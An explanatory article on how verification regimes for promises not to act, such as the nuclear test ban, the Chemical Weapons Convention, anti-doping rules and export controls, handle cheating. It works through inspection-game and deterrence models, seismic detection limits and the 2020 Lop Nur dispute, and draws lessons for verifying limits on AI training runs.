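# How verification of promises not to act has dealt with cheating, and what that means for AI

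## What is a promise not to do something, and how is it checked?

A *negative commitment* is a promise not to do something, and one violation breaks it. States have promised not to test nuclear weapons or hold chemical weapons. Athletes agree not to dope as a condition of competing, and buyers of controlled American technology agree not to pass it on to barred customers. Researchers have proposed similar promises for artificial intelligence (AI), such as not training models above an agreed size. *Verification* is the process of monitoring what the parties do, judging the evidence and deciding whether each party complies.

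A promise not to do something is harder to check than a promise to do something. A state that promises to destroy a stockpile can invite witnesses to watch, but no single event can show that it has kept a promise never to build another. One reliable sighting proves a violation, but even after years without one, the state may have cheated unseen.

How much reassurance a clean report gives depends on how likely the monitors are to catch cheating. Suppose a party is cheating with probability *p*, the monitors would catch it with probability *d* in each period, and they never accuse an innocent party. If they find nothing in one period, the probability of cheating falls to *p*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *pd*), which is zero only if the monitors never miss. With *p* at 10% and *d* at 80%, one clean report lowers the probability to about 2%, and a second lowers it to about 0.4% if the chances of detection in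 the two periods are independent. But if the party cheats where nobody looks, every search fails for the same reason, and the tenth clean report adds almost nothing to the first.

Complete verifiability is therefore neither attainable nor necessary, according to *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) and the London research group VERTIC. The handbook's test is whether a system has a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation in time for the other parties to respond. Which violations are significant depends on the weapon and on how far the parties trust each other, so the same verification measures can be adequate for one treaty or decade and inadequate for another.

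### From definition to penalty

A working regime has to define the forbidden act, take declarations, monitor, inspect, reach a formal finding and penalise.

What monitors look for depends on how the treaty defines the banned act. Under Article I of CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022), each state promises not to set off any nuclear explosion, so monitors look for a physical event, whatever its purpose. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), whether a chemical is banned depends largely on purpose. The *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) from the OPCW, the convention's inspectorate, explains that any toxic chemical becomes a chemical weapon when someone uses its toxicity to kill or harm people, whether it was made in a laboratory or came from an animal such as a frog. Police may use tear gas against rioters, but an army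 that uses it as a method of warfare breaks the convention. An inspector who finds a toxic chemical in a factory therefore has to learn what it is for before she can judge whether it is a weapon.

UNIDIR and VERTIC point out that total bans are almost always easier to check than limits, because finding any banned item is enough to show a violation. This was one reason American and Soviet negotiators agreed in 1987 to ban intermediate-range missiles entirely rather than allow a few. An AI agreement might well set a limit instead. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) gives the example of a cap on the computation used to train one model, along with possible rules on training data and algorithms. Under such a cap, a busy data centre would not by itself prove a violation.

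A *declaration* is a party's own statement of the sites, stocks or activities that the rules cover. According to *Fundamental Provisions*, by India's national authority for the CWC, states must report any chemical weapons and related facilities they have had since 1946, as well as civilian plants that handle certain chemicals above set amounts. Declarations give inspectors a list to check, and leaving out a plant that must be reported is itself a violation. An *undeclared site* is an unreported place where covered activity happens, such as an arms depot missing from a state's list of chemical weapons stores.

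*Monitoring* means collecting evidence about what the parties do, through instruments or human observers. The test-ban treaty's monitoring network is planned to have 337 facilities, over 90% of which are running. They record shockwaves in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. Signatory states receive the place, time, depth and magnitude of a suspected nuclear explosion within hours, according to the treaty's organisation in Vienna (CTBTO, 2026). States also have *national technical means*, which are their own satellites, sensors and intelligence, used without the other side's help. The usual example is a satellite photographing a desert test range. UNIDIR and VERTIC name two limits of satellites that matter for computing: they can miss facilities hidden underground and small activities inside large building complexes.

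Every monitoring system has a *detection threshold*, the smallest violation it can reliably identify. A seismic network may register every explosion above a certain size and miss many smaller ones. A *false alarm* is an apparent sign of cheating by a party that complied, as when a large mining blast resembles a nuclear test. Analysts who lower the threshold to catch smaller violations usually have more false alarms to sift through. The test-ban treaty text published by CTBTO commits states to help clear up cases where a chemical explosion might be mistaken for a nuclear test.

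Inspectors visit sites when instruments cannot settle whether a party has kept its promise. A *routine inspection* is a scheduled or random visit to a declared site. The OPCW carried out 200 such visits to chemical plants in 39 states in 2025 and planned 210 for 2026, though its Director-General warned that travel costs and poor security might prevent it from completing them. A *challenge inspection* is a visit to any site, declared or not, because another party suspects a violation. Only this kind of inspection reaches undeclared sites, where a cheat would choose to work. Under the convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, a state may request one at "any facility or location" on another member's territory, such as an undeclared military laboratory.

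Hosts fear that inspections will expose their secrets, and some of that fear is legitimate. *Managed access* is a set of rules that lets a host protect unrelated secrets while inspectors check for a violation. UNIDIR and VERTIC describe hosts covering equipment or switching off certain computers, and a missile treaty under which inspectors X-rayed canisters at a resolution too coarse to reveal the missile's design. Under the test-ban treaty, a state may not use managed access to hide a violation, and if it restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance by other means. Export authorities have a narrower tool, the *end-use check*, which is a visit or inquiry to confirm that an exported item is with its approved user. For example, an official might count the chips in a buyer's server racks and compare their serial numbers with the licence.

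A *formal finding* is an official decision by the responsible body that a violation took place, for example a ruling that an athlete used a banned steroid. Under the two arms treaties, inspectors do not make this decision. After a challenge inspection for chemical weapons, they report the facts and how much access they were given, and under Article IX an Executive Council of member states then considers whether anyone broke the convention. This keeps international officials from ruling against governments, but it also lets governments ignore violations and can prevent inspectors from acting until they receive a request. When allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan's civil war reached the OPCW, the Director-General told the Council that the staff had no authority to act on their own initiative.

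The two treaty bodies have similar powers to penalize violators. Under Article V of the test-ban treaty, the conference of member states may suspend a violator's rights under the treaty, recommend collective measures such as sanctions, or take the case to the United Nations. NTI's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)* lists nearly the same powers for chemical weapons. Neither body can fine a state or compel it by force. Both depend on the UN Security Council for that, and any of the council's five permanent members can veto a resolution. A penalty deters a party only if it expects to be caught and penalized.

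### Four regimes

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, binds states and requires them to forbid their citizens and companies to carry out nuclear explosions. By July 2026, the CTBTO counted 188 signatures and 179 ratifications. The treaty is still not in force because all of 44 named states must ratify it first, and nine have not, including the United States, Russia and China. A preparatory commission with nearly 300 staff already coordinates a working network of monitoring stations, which the host states own and operate. But no state can demand an inspection, and the bodies that would judge and punish a violation do not yet exist. States have tested on ten occasions since 1996, compared with more than 2,000 tests in the five decades before. The end of the Cold War arms race explains some of that fall, so the treaty cannot explain all of it.

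The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997 and has 193 member states. Its first article, as printed in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *CWC Text Excerpts*, obliges them "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or retain chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, both inspects members and judges their compliance. Its Technical Secretariat carries out the inspections, its 41-member Executive Council considers the evidence, and the conference of all members can suspend a violator's rights on the Council's recommendation. National courts handle cases against individuals who make or use such weapons.

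The World Anti-Doping Code binds individuals. Athletes come under it through the roughly 700 sports organisations that have signed it, including international federations and national anti-doping agencies. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) writes the list of prohibited substances, accredits the laboratories and audits the signatories. The federations and national agencies do most of the testing and collect blood and urine samples, often without notice. Leading athletes must also declare where they will be each day so that testers can find them. Disciplinary panels impose bans, and the Court of Arbitration for Sport in Lausanne hears appeals. A laboratory finding normally establishes the violation without proof of intent, so the panels avoid the argument over purpose that complicates chemical weapons cases.

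US export controls restrict who may receive certain goods, software and technical knowledge. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes most of the rules for civilian technology with military uses, grants or refuses licences, and conducts end-use checks. It can fine firms and cut them off from American goods, while the Justice Department prosecutes serious cases. The rules bind exporters in the United States. They also bind many foreign firms, because they still apply when a buyer resells American goods abroad.

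Export controls differ from the other three regimes in that one state imposes them. The government of a barred buyer has promised nothing, so it has no duty to make declarations to Washington or admit inspectors, and it may regard evasion as a service to the nation. American officials generally need the host government's consent to visit a warehouse abroad. Under an arms treaty, each side accepts inspections so that it can inspect the other, but a barred buyer's government gains nothing comparable by admitting inspectors. However, Washington can change a rule without negotiating with the countries it targets, and can punish any firm within its reach without an international vote. The closest thing to a promise not to act under these controls is an approved buyer's promise not to resell. Export controls can therefore show how well a state tracks hardware through unwilling countries, but they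 are weaker evidence of how governments behave once they have agreed to a mutual ban.

| Regime | Physical trace of a violation | Parties | Violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-ban treaty | Shockwaves, sound waves and radioactive particles, often measurable far away | 188 signatory states; not in force | State |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Munitions, equipment and chemical residues, mostly measurable only on the spot | 193 states | State; persons under national law |
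| World Anti-Doping Code | Substances or their breakdown products in blood and urine, for a limited time | About 700 sports organisations, and the athletes under them | Person; sometimes a sports organisation |
| US export controls | None from the sale itself; goods in the wrong place and false paperwork | One state makes the rules | Firm or person |

### What an AI training run needs

A *training run* is the process that produces a model. Over days to months, many AI chips work through large quantities of data and repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its output. *Compute* is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A run on 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and kept at 40% of that speed, performs about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. If each chip with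 its share of cooling and networking draws 1.4 kilowatts, the site needs 14 megawatts, about as much as ten thousand American homes. The chips sit in a data centre, a building with heavy electrical supply, cooling and fast links between machines. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that data centres contain many specialised components besides the chips. A run also needs engineers to prepare the data, write the software and restart the work when machines fail.

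The same hardware that trains an AI model can lawfully serve customers the next day. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* therefore distinguishes between an unauthorised data centre and an unauthorised training run inside a known one. A data centre that a state fails to declare is like an undeclared chemical weapons site. A forbidden run inside a declared data centre is more like the misuse of a lawful chemical plant, because inspectors know where to look but must still work out what the equipment is doing. A cheat could make either violation harder to detect by using fewer chips for longer, since half the chips can do the same calculation in twice the time, or by spreading training over many smaller sites, which developers are getting better at doing.

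## When does the risk of being caught deter cheating?

Before breaking a promise, a party can weigh what it would gain by getting away with it against what it would lose if others punished it. Let *G* be the gain from cheating without punishment and *L* the loss if a penalty follows, both compared with complying. From here on, *p* is the probability that monitors detect the violation, and *q* is the probability that detection leads to a penalty. The chance of punishment is *pq*, so a cheat can expect (1 − *pq*)*G* − *pqL*. Cheating does not pay when this sum is negative, which means when

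*pq* > *G*/(*G* + *L*).

Suppose *G* is 10 and *L* is 30. Then *pq* must exceed 10/40, or 0.25. If 60% of detected violations lead to a penalty, monitors have to catch more than about 42% of violations. If only 20% do, no detection rate is high enough, because *pq* is only 0.2 even when monitors catch every violation, and a cheater still expects to gain 2 (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30). To deter cheating, the other parties would then have to punish detected violations more often or raise *L* above 40.

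*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives the same condition for arms control treaties, but assumes that detection always brings a sanction, so that *q* is 1. That assumption is optimistic. *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Ikle, 1960) had already examined what happens after detection, because the risk of being caught deters only a violator who fears consequences larger than the gain.

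No one can directly observe another government's *G* and *L*, and some parties would behave the same way whatever those values were. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) models a state that does not know whether its treaty partner is a violator, a complier or a "deterrable". Only a deterrable partner changes its behaviour because of monitoring. The best detection threshold for the state depends on how likely each type is, and in some cases the state does best not to verify at all.

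Officials have often complained that such models treat even states that have ratified a treaty as potential cheats. Avenhaus replies that an analyst can't show that compliance is a state's best choice without working out what the state would gain or lose by cheating.

### Repeated checks and false alarms

Weak checks can add up to a strong deterrent. If each of 12 independent checks has a 10% chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one catches it is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. In the example above, one such check could not deter anyone, even if detection always led to a penalty, but 12 would deter if at least 35% of detections did.

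Repeated checks help only if the violation lasts long enough. A hidden stockpile is there for all 12 monthly visits, but an act that takes one day may coincide with only one check or none. The checks also have to be independent, and often they aren't, because inspectors may reuse the same instrument or the same incomplete list of sites. Suppose half of all cheats have a hiding place that inspectors never visit, while the other half face a 20% chance of detection at each check. The average chance per check is still 10%, but 12 checks now catch only about 47% of cheats, and no number of checks can catch more than half. Cheats who know their hiding place is safe have no reason to fear the checks. Adding a different method, such as satellite images or tips from insiders, may therefore do more good than repeating the same visit.

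More checking also produces more false alarms, which can far outnumber real ones when violations are rare. Suppose one site in 1,000 is breaking the rules, and a test detects 90% of violations but also raises an alarm at 1% of innocent sites. For every 1,000 sites tested, there will be on average 0.9 real alarms and about 10 false ones, so only about 8% of alarms are real. If a second test has the same error rates, and its errors are independent of the first test's, about 89% of the sites flagged by both tests will be breaking the rules. But requiring both tests to agree reduces the share of violations caught from 90% to 81%.

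False alarms weaken deterrence in two ways. A council of governments will hesitate to punish anyone on evidence that is wrong 92% of the time, so *q* falls. False alarms also make compliance less attractive, because they disrupt innocent parties' work and put them under suspicion. In Avenhaus's model, if a complying party faces a false alarm with probability *a* and loses *F* when one occurs, *pq* has to exceed (*G* + *aF*)/(*G* + *L*) to deter cheating. With *a* at 10% and *F* at 10, the threshold in the example rises from 0.25 to 0.275.

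### Why inspectors should be unpredictable

So far *p* has been a fixed number. In practice, inspectors choose when and where to look, and a cheat tries to guess their choices. Game theorists call this an inspection game. They began to study such games in the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned work on treaty inspections. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys this work and its uses in auditing, insurance and environmental protection.

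*A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962), written for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, models an inspector who has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a longer series of items or events. One example is a test ban under which inspectors can investigate only some of the seismic events they record. The other party can count the inspections as they happen and chooses when to cheat.

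The smallest version has two periods, one inspection and at most one violation. The party gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 1 if it is caught. The table shows the party's result for each combination of choices in period 1.

| | Party complies in period 1 | Party cheats in period 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits in period 1 | +1: no visits remain, so it cheats safely in period 2 | −1: the inspector catches it |
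| Inspector saves the visit | 0: the visit in period 2 deters it | +1: it cheats undetected |

Neither side can do well with a fixed plan. If the inspector always visits in period 1, the party waits and cheats in period 2, and if the inspector always saves the visit for period 2, the party cheats in period 1. An inspector who knew that the party would cheat in period 1 would visit then. The only equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone, is for both to act at random. Von Stengel (2014) calculates in *Recursive Inspection Games* that if the inspector's loss always equals the party's gain, the inspector should visit in period 1 with probability 1/3, and the party should cheat in period 1 with the same probability. The party then expects to gain 1/3 whether it cheats in period 1 or waits.

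The same paper extends Dresher's game to any number of periods, inspections and violations. An inspector normally does not know how many violations they have missed, but von Stengel proves that the best odds of inspecting do not depend on that number, as long as the penalty for each violation is proportional to the gain from it. If detection stops the cheating but brings no further penalty, an inspector with three visits to make in 12 months should choose every set of three months with equal probability.

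Small changes in the rules can greatly change the best inspection schedule. In *On the Inspection Game*, Ferguson and Melolidakis consider a customs inspector and a smuggler who can try again every day, even after being caught. In one of their examples, the inspector can inspect only once in 20 days and should do so on the first day with probability one half.

Inspectors who cover several places also have to decide whether to divide their effort. According to *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, the answer depends on whether later days of inspection add more to the chance of detection than the first days do. Suppose an agency has ten inspector-days for two states, and five days in a state would detect a violation 10% of the time but ten days would detect it 60% of the time. If the agency splits its time equally, each state faces a 10% risk of detection. If it tosses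 a coin and spends all ten days in one state, each faces a 30% risk, which is enough to deter in the running example if a penalty always follows. If the first few days find most of what there is to find, the agency should instead split its time evenly.

Real inspections are often less random than they look. In 1997 the city treasurer of Munich complained that fines from passengers without tickets covered only about half the cost of the ticket inspectors. In Avenhaus's model, fines should have covered the whole cost. One explanation Avenhaus gives is that regular fare dodgers had learned to recognise the inspectors and got away before the check.

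### Do heavier penalties reduce cheating?

In the deterrence condition, a larger *L* lowers the detection rate needed to deter cheating. But inspectors may respond to a heavier penalty by checking less. Tsebelis (1989) argues in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* that when neither side moves first, a heavier penalty changes how often the police enforce the law but not the crime rate.

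Suppose an inspection costs the inspector 1, and catching a cheat is worth 20. Inspecting is worthwhile only if the chance of cheating is above 5%. Below that rate inspectors stop inspecting, which makes cheating safer, and above it they inspect, which makes cheating riskier. The equilibrium cheating rate is therefore 5%, whatever the penalty. The penalty does affect how often inspectors have to visit to make the party indifferent between cheating and complying. If *G* is 10, *L* is 30 and every inspection of a cheat leads to a penalty, they have to inspect 25% of the time. If *L* rises to 90, inspections fall to 10% and the cheating rate remains 5%.

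The result depends on what inspectors gain from catching someone. In Avenhaus's model of the Munich trains, the transport company keeps the fines, so a heavier fine also makes inspections more profitable. The share of passengers checked is the fare divided by the fine, and the share travelling without a ticket is the cost of a check divided by the fine. With a fare of 3 euros, a fine of 60 euros and a cost of 1.50 euros per check, the company checks 5% of passengers, and 2.5% travel without a ticket. Doubling the fine halves both shares. International arms inspectors collect no fines, so they are closer to Tsebelis's police than to the transport company.

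Other political scientists and economists disputed Tsebelis's argument. In *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990), Bianco objected that police and offenders meet repeatedly, so a single round is the wrong model, and Ordeshook that two players are too few and the analysis contains technical errors. *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?* (Hirshleifer and Rasmusen, 1992) showed that the result fails if the policymaker moves first. Even when both sides move at once, it holds only if they choose between separate options, such as inspecting or not, and only for small enough changes in the payoffs. For example, if a penalty is so light that people gain from cheating even when caught, everyone cheats, and raising the penalty enough to remove that gain reduces cheating. Tsebelis defended his conclusion in *Penalty and Crime* (1993) with two more models, one in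 which each side is uncertain about the other and one with more than two options. In both, penalties again changed only police behaviour.

The argument also requires people to think through how inspectors will react to a new penalty, and then how to react to that. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tested the theory in two laboratory experiments and concluded that heavier punishment does deter, because people reason only a limited number of steps ahead. Governments employ analysts to think further ahead, so they may behave more as the theory predicts than laboratory volunteers do. However, Tsebelis's result matters mainly for regimes in which inspectors decide case by case whether a visit is worthwhile. A regime can avoid the problem by committing to a rate of inspection.

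### Announcing the odds in advance

Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*, noticed that an inspector can announce how likely an inspection is, but the other party to the agreement cannot openly threaten to break its word, because it has already promised to comply.

In the example with *G* at 10 and *L* at 30, a rational party stops cheating altogether if the inspector commits to checking 26% of the time, because complying is then the better choice. If *L* rises to 90, committing to check 11% of the time is enough. With such a commitment, heavier penalties reduce the number of inspections needed, and cheating stops instead of continuing at 5%.

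Commitment also helps in Dresher's two-period game. Maschler assumed that even a violation the inspector catches is a loss for the inspector, because the regime has failed to deter it. Suppose a caught violation is half as bad for the inspector as an undetected one. By von Stengel's formulas, the party then cheats in period 1 with probability 2/3, and the chance that it cheats at some point is 78%. If the inspector instead announces a probability just above 1/3 for a visit in period 1, the party complies as long as a visit remains. It cheats only if the inspector has used the visit early, which happens about a third of the time. The inspector's expected loss falls by half, although the probability of a visit in period 1 hardly changes.

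The announcement has to be believable, but once the party complies, each visit looks like a waste of money and the inspector is tempted to skip it. Von Stengel, following Maschler, imagines a roulette wheel whose odds the other side can verify. A treaty might do something similar with a protected inspection budget and a public method of drawing sites by lot. Von Stengel also suggests that a treaty could set an overall frequency of inspections instead of a fixed number, so that there would be no last visit after which cheating is safe.

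Inspectors can also announce how sensitive their tests are. In Avenhaus's version, the inspector always checks, but chooses how many false alarms to tolerate to catch more violations. The best policy is to announce the lowest false-alarm rate that still deters cheating. Without such a commitment, full compliance cannot last in his model, because an inspector who was sure that the party was complying would stop checking to avoid false alarms.

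Inspectors should announce how likely inspections are but keep the dates secret. Avenhaus considers a plant that receives a thorough inspection at the end of each year, where the gain from cheating grows steadily until inspectors discover it. If that is the only inspection, the penalty must exceed a full year's gain to deter cheating. Now suppose the inspector adds one visit during the year that never misses a violation or raises a false alarm. If the operator can see the visit happen, the best date is the middle of the year, because the operator could otherwise start cheating just after an early visit or well before a late one. The penalty then has to exceed only half a year's gain. If the operator cannot tell when the check takes place, as with some remote monitoring, and the inspector picks the date at random from roughly the first 63% of the year, a penalty of about 37% of the year's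 gain is enough.

In this model, the speed of detection matters because early detection reduces the gain from cheating. Since 1972, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear material, has aimed to deter diversion "by the risk of early detection". *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) treats that aim as the inspector's main objective. War on the Rocks also raises the question of whether violations of AI agreements would be detected soon enough for detection to be useful.

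### Certainty and severity of punishment

Criminologists have tested parts of this theory on real offenders. Durlauf and Nagin separate the probability of punishment from its severity, which they measure by the length of a prison sentence. These correspond to *pq* and *L* in the deterrence condition. With *G* at 10, *L* at 30 and *pq* at 0.2, a cheat expects to gain 2. Doubling the probability turns that into an expected loss of 6, while doubling the severity turns it into an expected loss of 4. Raising the probability has the larger effect because it also makes the cheat less likely to keep the gain.

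Evidence from crime supports the same conclusion more strongly. Daniel Nagin's 2013 review, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, found much more consistent evidence that the certainty of punishment deters crime than that its severity does, and attributed the effect of certainty mainly to the risk of getting caught. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009) notes that many field studies have failed to find that heavier punishment reduces crime. One explanation, based on Tsebelis's argument, is that the police may have become less vigilant as penalties rose. Another is that the last years of a long sentence are too distant to influence someone deciding whether to rob a shop tonight.

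These findings probably apply best to individual athletes and the people who run smuggling firms because, like the offenders in crime studies, they face personal penalties from an authority that can impose them. An athlete deciding whether to dope may well care more about the chance of a positive test than about whether the ban lasts two years or four.

It is harder to tell what deters governments, because there are too few of them, and too few known violations, for the kind of statistical study that supports the research on crime. Governments can also do more than burglars to avoid detection, because they control their own territory and have intelligence services to watch the inspectors. But they may not know how much a rival's satellites can see, and so may overestimate the risk of being caught. The stakes can also be far higher. A government that believes a secret weapon would save it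 from invasion might put *G* at 100 where another puts it at 10. With *L* still at 30, *pq* would have to exceed 0.77 to deter it.

Crime and treaty-breaking differ most in *q*, the chance that being caught leads to a penalty. Studies of crime take place where police, prosecutors and courts already exist, so an arrest usually has some consequence, and raising the risk of arrest raises the risk of punishment. If a government expects its allies to block any penalty for breaking a treaty, *q* is close to zero, and a higher risk of being caught will not deter that government.

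## How small a nuclear test can monitoring detect?

The test-ban treaty forbids nuclear explosions of every size, but its monitoring network can reliably identify only the larger ones. The head of the treaty's organisation puts the detection threshold at about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3% of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb (Floyd, 2026, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*). Below that, the chance of detection depends on where the test takes place, what rock surrounds it and whether the state has tried to muffle it. Since February 2026, the United States and China have been arguing about a signal from western China that was far below the threshold and may have been a small earthquake.

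### The International Monitoring System

When complete, the treaty's International Monitoring System will have 170 seismic, 11 hydroacoustic (underwater sound), 60 infrasound (low-frequency sound) and 80 radionuclide stations, plus 16 laboratories to analyse the radionuclide stations' air samples. In February 2026 the CTBTO counted 307 of these 337 facilities as certified. States have tested only underground since 1980, so detection relies mainly on the seismic stations.

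Analysts locate an event by comparing the times at which its waves reach different stations. According to Kitov's *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020, using waveform* (2026), once all 50 primary seismic stations are running, at least three will lie within 20 degrees (about 2,200 km) of any point on the continents. Many stations are arrays, groups of instruments spread over several kilometres. Combining their recordings strengthens the signal relative to the noise, in theory by the square root of the number of instruments, so an array of 16 is up to four times as sensitive as a single instrument.

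Analysts then have to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outward in all directions, which produces strong compressional waves, in which the ground moves back and forth along the direction of travel. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces more shear waves, in which the ground moves from side to side. Explosions also produce weaker surface waves than earthquakes of similar size. Analysts can rule out a bomb if the event was 30 km down, because nobody can drill that deep. These methods work well for large events that many stations record. With a small event, the shear and surface waves may be lost in the background noise, and the few remaining recordings may fit either an explosion or an earthquake.

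Seismic waves can't show that an explosion was nuclear, because a large chemical blast produces much the same pattern. The best evidence is radioactive xenon, a gas produced by fission that can seep out of the ground and drift to a detector. But the gas may stay underground, and some factories that make medical isotopes release it too. The most useful form, xenon-133, also loses half its radioactivity about every five days.

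### What the network has caught

Floyd reports that the network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. The first, in 2006, had a yield of less than a kilotonne (1,000 tonnes of TNT) and took place before many of the stations existed. Detectors picked up xenon from that test and, nearly two months after the explosion, from the 2013 test. They picked up none from the 2009 test.

This is good evidence that the network can catch an ordinary underground test of about a kilotonne. It is weaker evidence that the network can catch secret tests, because North Korea announced its tests and had little reason to muffle them. India announced that it had tested two devices, each below a kilotonne, on 13 May 1998, when the network was still new, but seismologists found no sign of either. The devices may have been weaker than India claimed, or the loose ground around them may have absorbed the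 shock.

Seismologists estimate the yield of an explosion from its magnitude. For hard, old rock like that beneath the former Soviet test site in eastern Kazakhstan, a standard formula is

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*,

where *Y* is the yield in kilotonnes. An explosion of 500 tonnes then has a magnitude of about 4.2, and one of 10 tonnes a magnitude just under 3. The formula comes from much larger explosions, so it gives only a rough idea of the yield when the explosion is a few tonnes. Kitov estimates that the treaty organisation's standard bulletin for the region around Lop Nur, China's test site, is complete down to about magnitude 4.0 and misses many events below that.

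Monitors can detect smaller explosions at places they know well. Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin, experts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, wrote in 2020 that recordings of past events at a known test site may let the network detect new explosions there of a few tonnes or less (cited in Liang, 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). A computer slides the old recording along the new data and looks for a match. The 500-tonne figure is therefore a cautious estimate of what the network can identify worldwide, and the chance of catching a smaller test varies from place to place.

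### How muffling works

A state can make a test look smaller by setting off the device inside a large underground cavity, a method known as decoupling. In an ordinary underground test, the device is in close contact with the rock, so the blast crushes the rock and sends a strong wave through it. In a big enough cavity, the hot gas spreads out first and presses on the walls more gently, so more of the rock springs back instead of breaking.

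The largest recorded reduction in apparent yield is a factor of 70, in a salt dome, according to a 2012 report by the US National Academies that Liang summarises. Cavities in hard rock would reduce it by a factor of 20 to 40. Long, tunnel-shaped cavities reduce it less. Kitov cites Soviet experiments with chemical explosives that gave a factor of around 5 to 10. The table applies these factors to a 300-tonne test and uses the Kazakhstan formula to calculate the magnitudes.

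| Where the device explodes | Reduction | Apparent yield | Rough magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| In close contact with rock | None | 300 tonnes | 4.1 |
| Tunnel-shaped cavity | 5 to 10 times | 30 to 60 tonnes | 3.3 to 3.5 |
| Large cavity in hard rock | 20 to 40 times | 7.5 to 15 tonnes | 2.9 to 3.1 |
| Large cavity in salt | Up to 70 times | About 4 tonnes | 2.7 |

A 300-tonne test in a large cavity would look like one of roughly 4 to 15 tonnes, which is smaller than many mining blasts.

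Muffling a test is difficult and may not keep it hidden. Workers have to dig out and dispose of a large volume of rock, which satellites may photograph. Kitov points out that radioactive gas can escape through cracks in hard rock and reveal the test even if no seismic station detects it. The National Academies also concluded that uncertainty about how much a cavity would muffle the explosion would be a difficult technical challenge for the tester. If a government expects a cavity to reduce the signal by a factor of 40 but it achieves only a factor of 10, the signal will be four times as large as planned.

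### What happened at Lop Nur on 22 June 2020?

On 6 February 2026, the US under secretary of state for arms control, DiNanno, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020 (DiNanno 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). DiNanno said that China had used decoupling to hide its tests and was preparing for others with yields in the hundreds of tonnes. The United States had voiced concerns about Chinese testing since 2019, but Liang describes this as its first direct accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory of the treaty.

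Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave more detail on 17 February. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports his statement that a seismic station in Kazakhstan measured a magnitude 2.75 event at Lop Nur, 720 km away. Yeaw thought it very unlikely to be anything but "a singular explosion".

On the day of the accusation, Floyd said that the CTBTO's network "did not detect any event consistent with the characteristics" of a nuclear test on the date of the alleged test, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this. Eleven days later, the CTBTO reported two very small seismic events on that date, 12 seconds apart, at 09:18 GMT. Both were far below the equivalent of 500 tonnes of TNT, and the organisation could not determine their cause with confidence from these data alone. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*,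 finds it unclear why the organisation waited to mention them. The two statements are consistent, because instruments can register an event that is too small for analysts to identify, but a reader of the first could easily have concluded that the stations had recorded nothing.

China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, drew an even stronger conclusion, arguing that Floyd's first statement "fully demonstrates" that the accusation is groundless (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna*, 2026). The statement does not show this, because a network that cannot identify tests below 500 tonnes cannot rule out a test that small. Li also accused Washington of inventing a pretext to resume its own testing. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other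 countries, so the American government did have a use for evidence of Chinese tests, and China had just as clear a reason to deny them.

NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, examined the signal independently. It found strong compressional waves compared with shear waves, as an explosion would produce, but warned that natural earthquakes can look similar, especially when only one station has a good recording. It also could not locate the source precisely, and concluded that it "cannot confirm or refute the allegation". According to Osugi, NORSAR estimated the size at the equivalent of 3 to 15 tonnes, which agrees with the figure of about 5 tonnes that the Kazakhstan formula gives for magnitude 2.75.

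#### The case for a test

The German research institute SWP takes the accusation more seriously. Its paper *China’s Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026) cites an American estimate of 10 tonnes, which would mean a real yield of 200 to 400 tonnes if China had muffled the explosion by a factor of 20 to 40. SWP also suggests that the second signal came from the cavity collapsing after the blast. Collapses follow some underground tests, including North Korea's 2017 test, when one came about eight minutes later.

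Two parts of this argument are weak. SWP reasons that 200 to 400 tonnes is too much for a permitted chemical experiment, so the event was probably nuclear. But it reaches that yield only by assuming that China muffled the explosion, which is part of what the United States has to prove. Without that assumption, the event is the size of a modest chemical blast. The second weakness is that the coordinates CTBTO gave for the two events are about 59 km apart, when an explosion and the collapse of its cavity should be in the same place. Osugi also notes that the coordinates are more than 100 km from the test site. Locations for such faint signals can be badly wrong, so this doesn't refute the collapse theory, but the seismic data give it little support.

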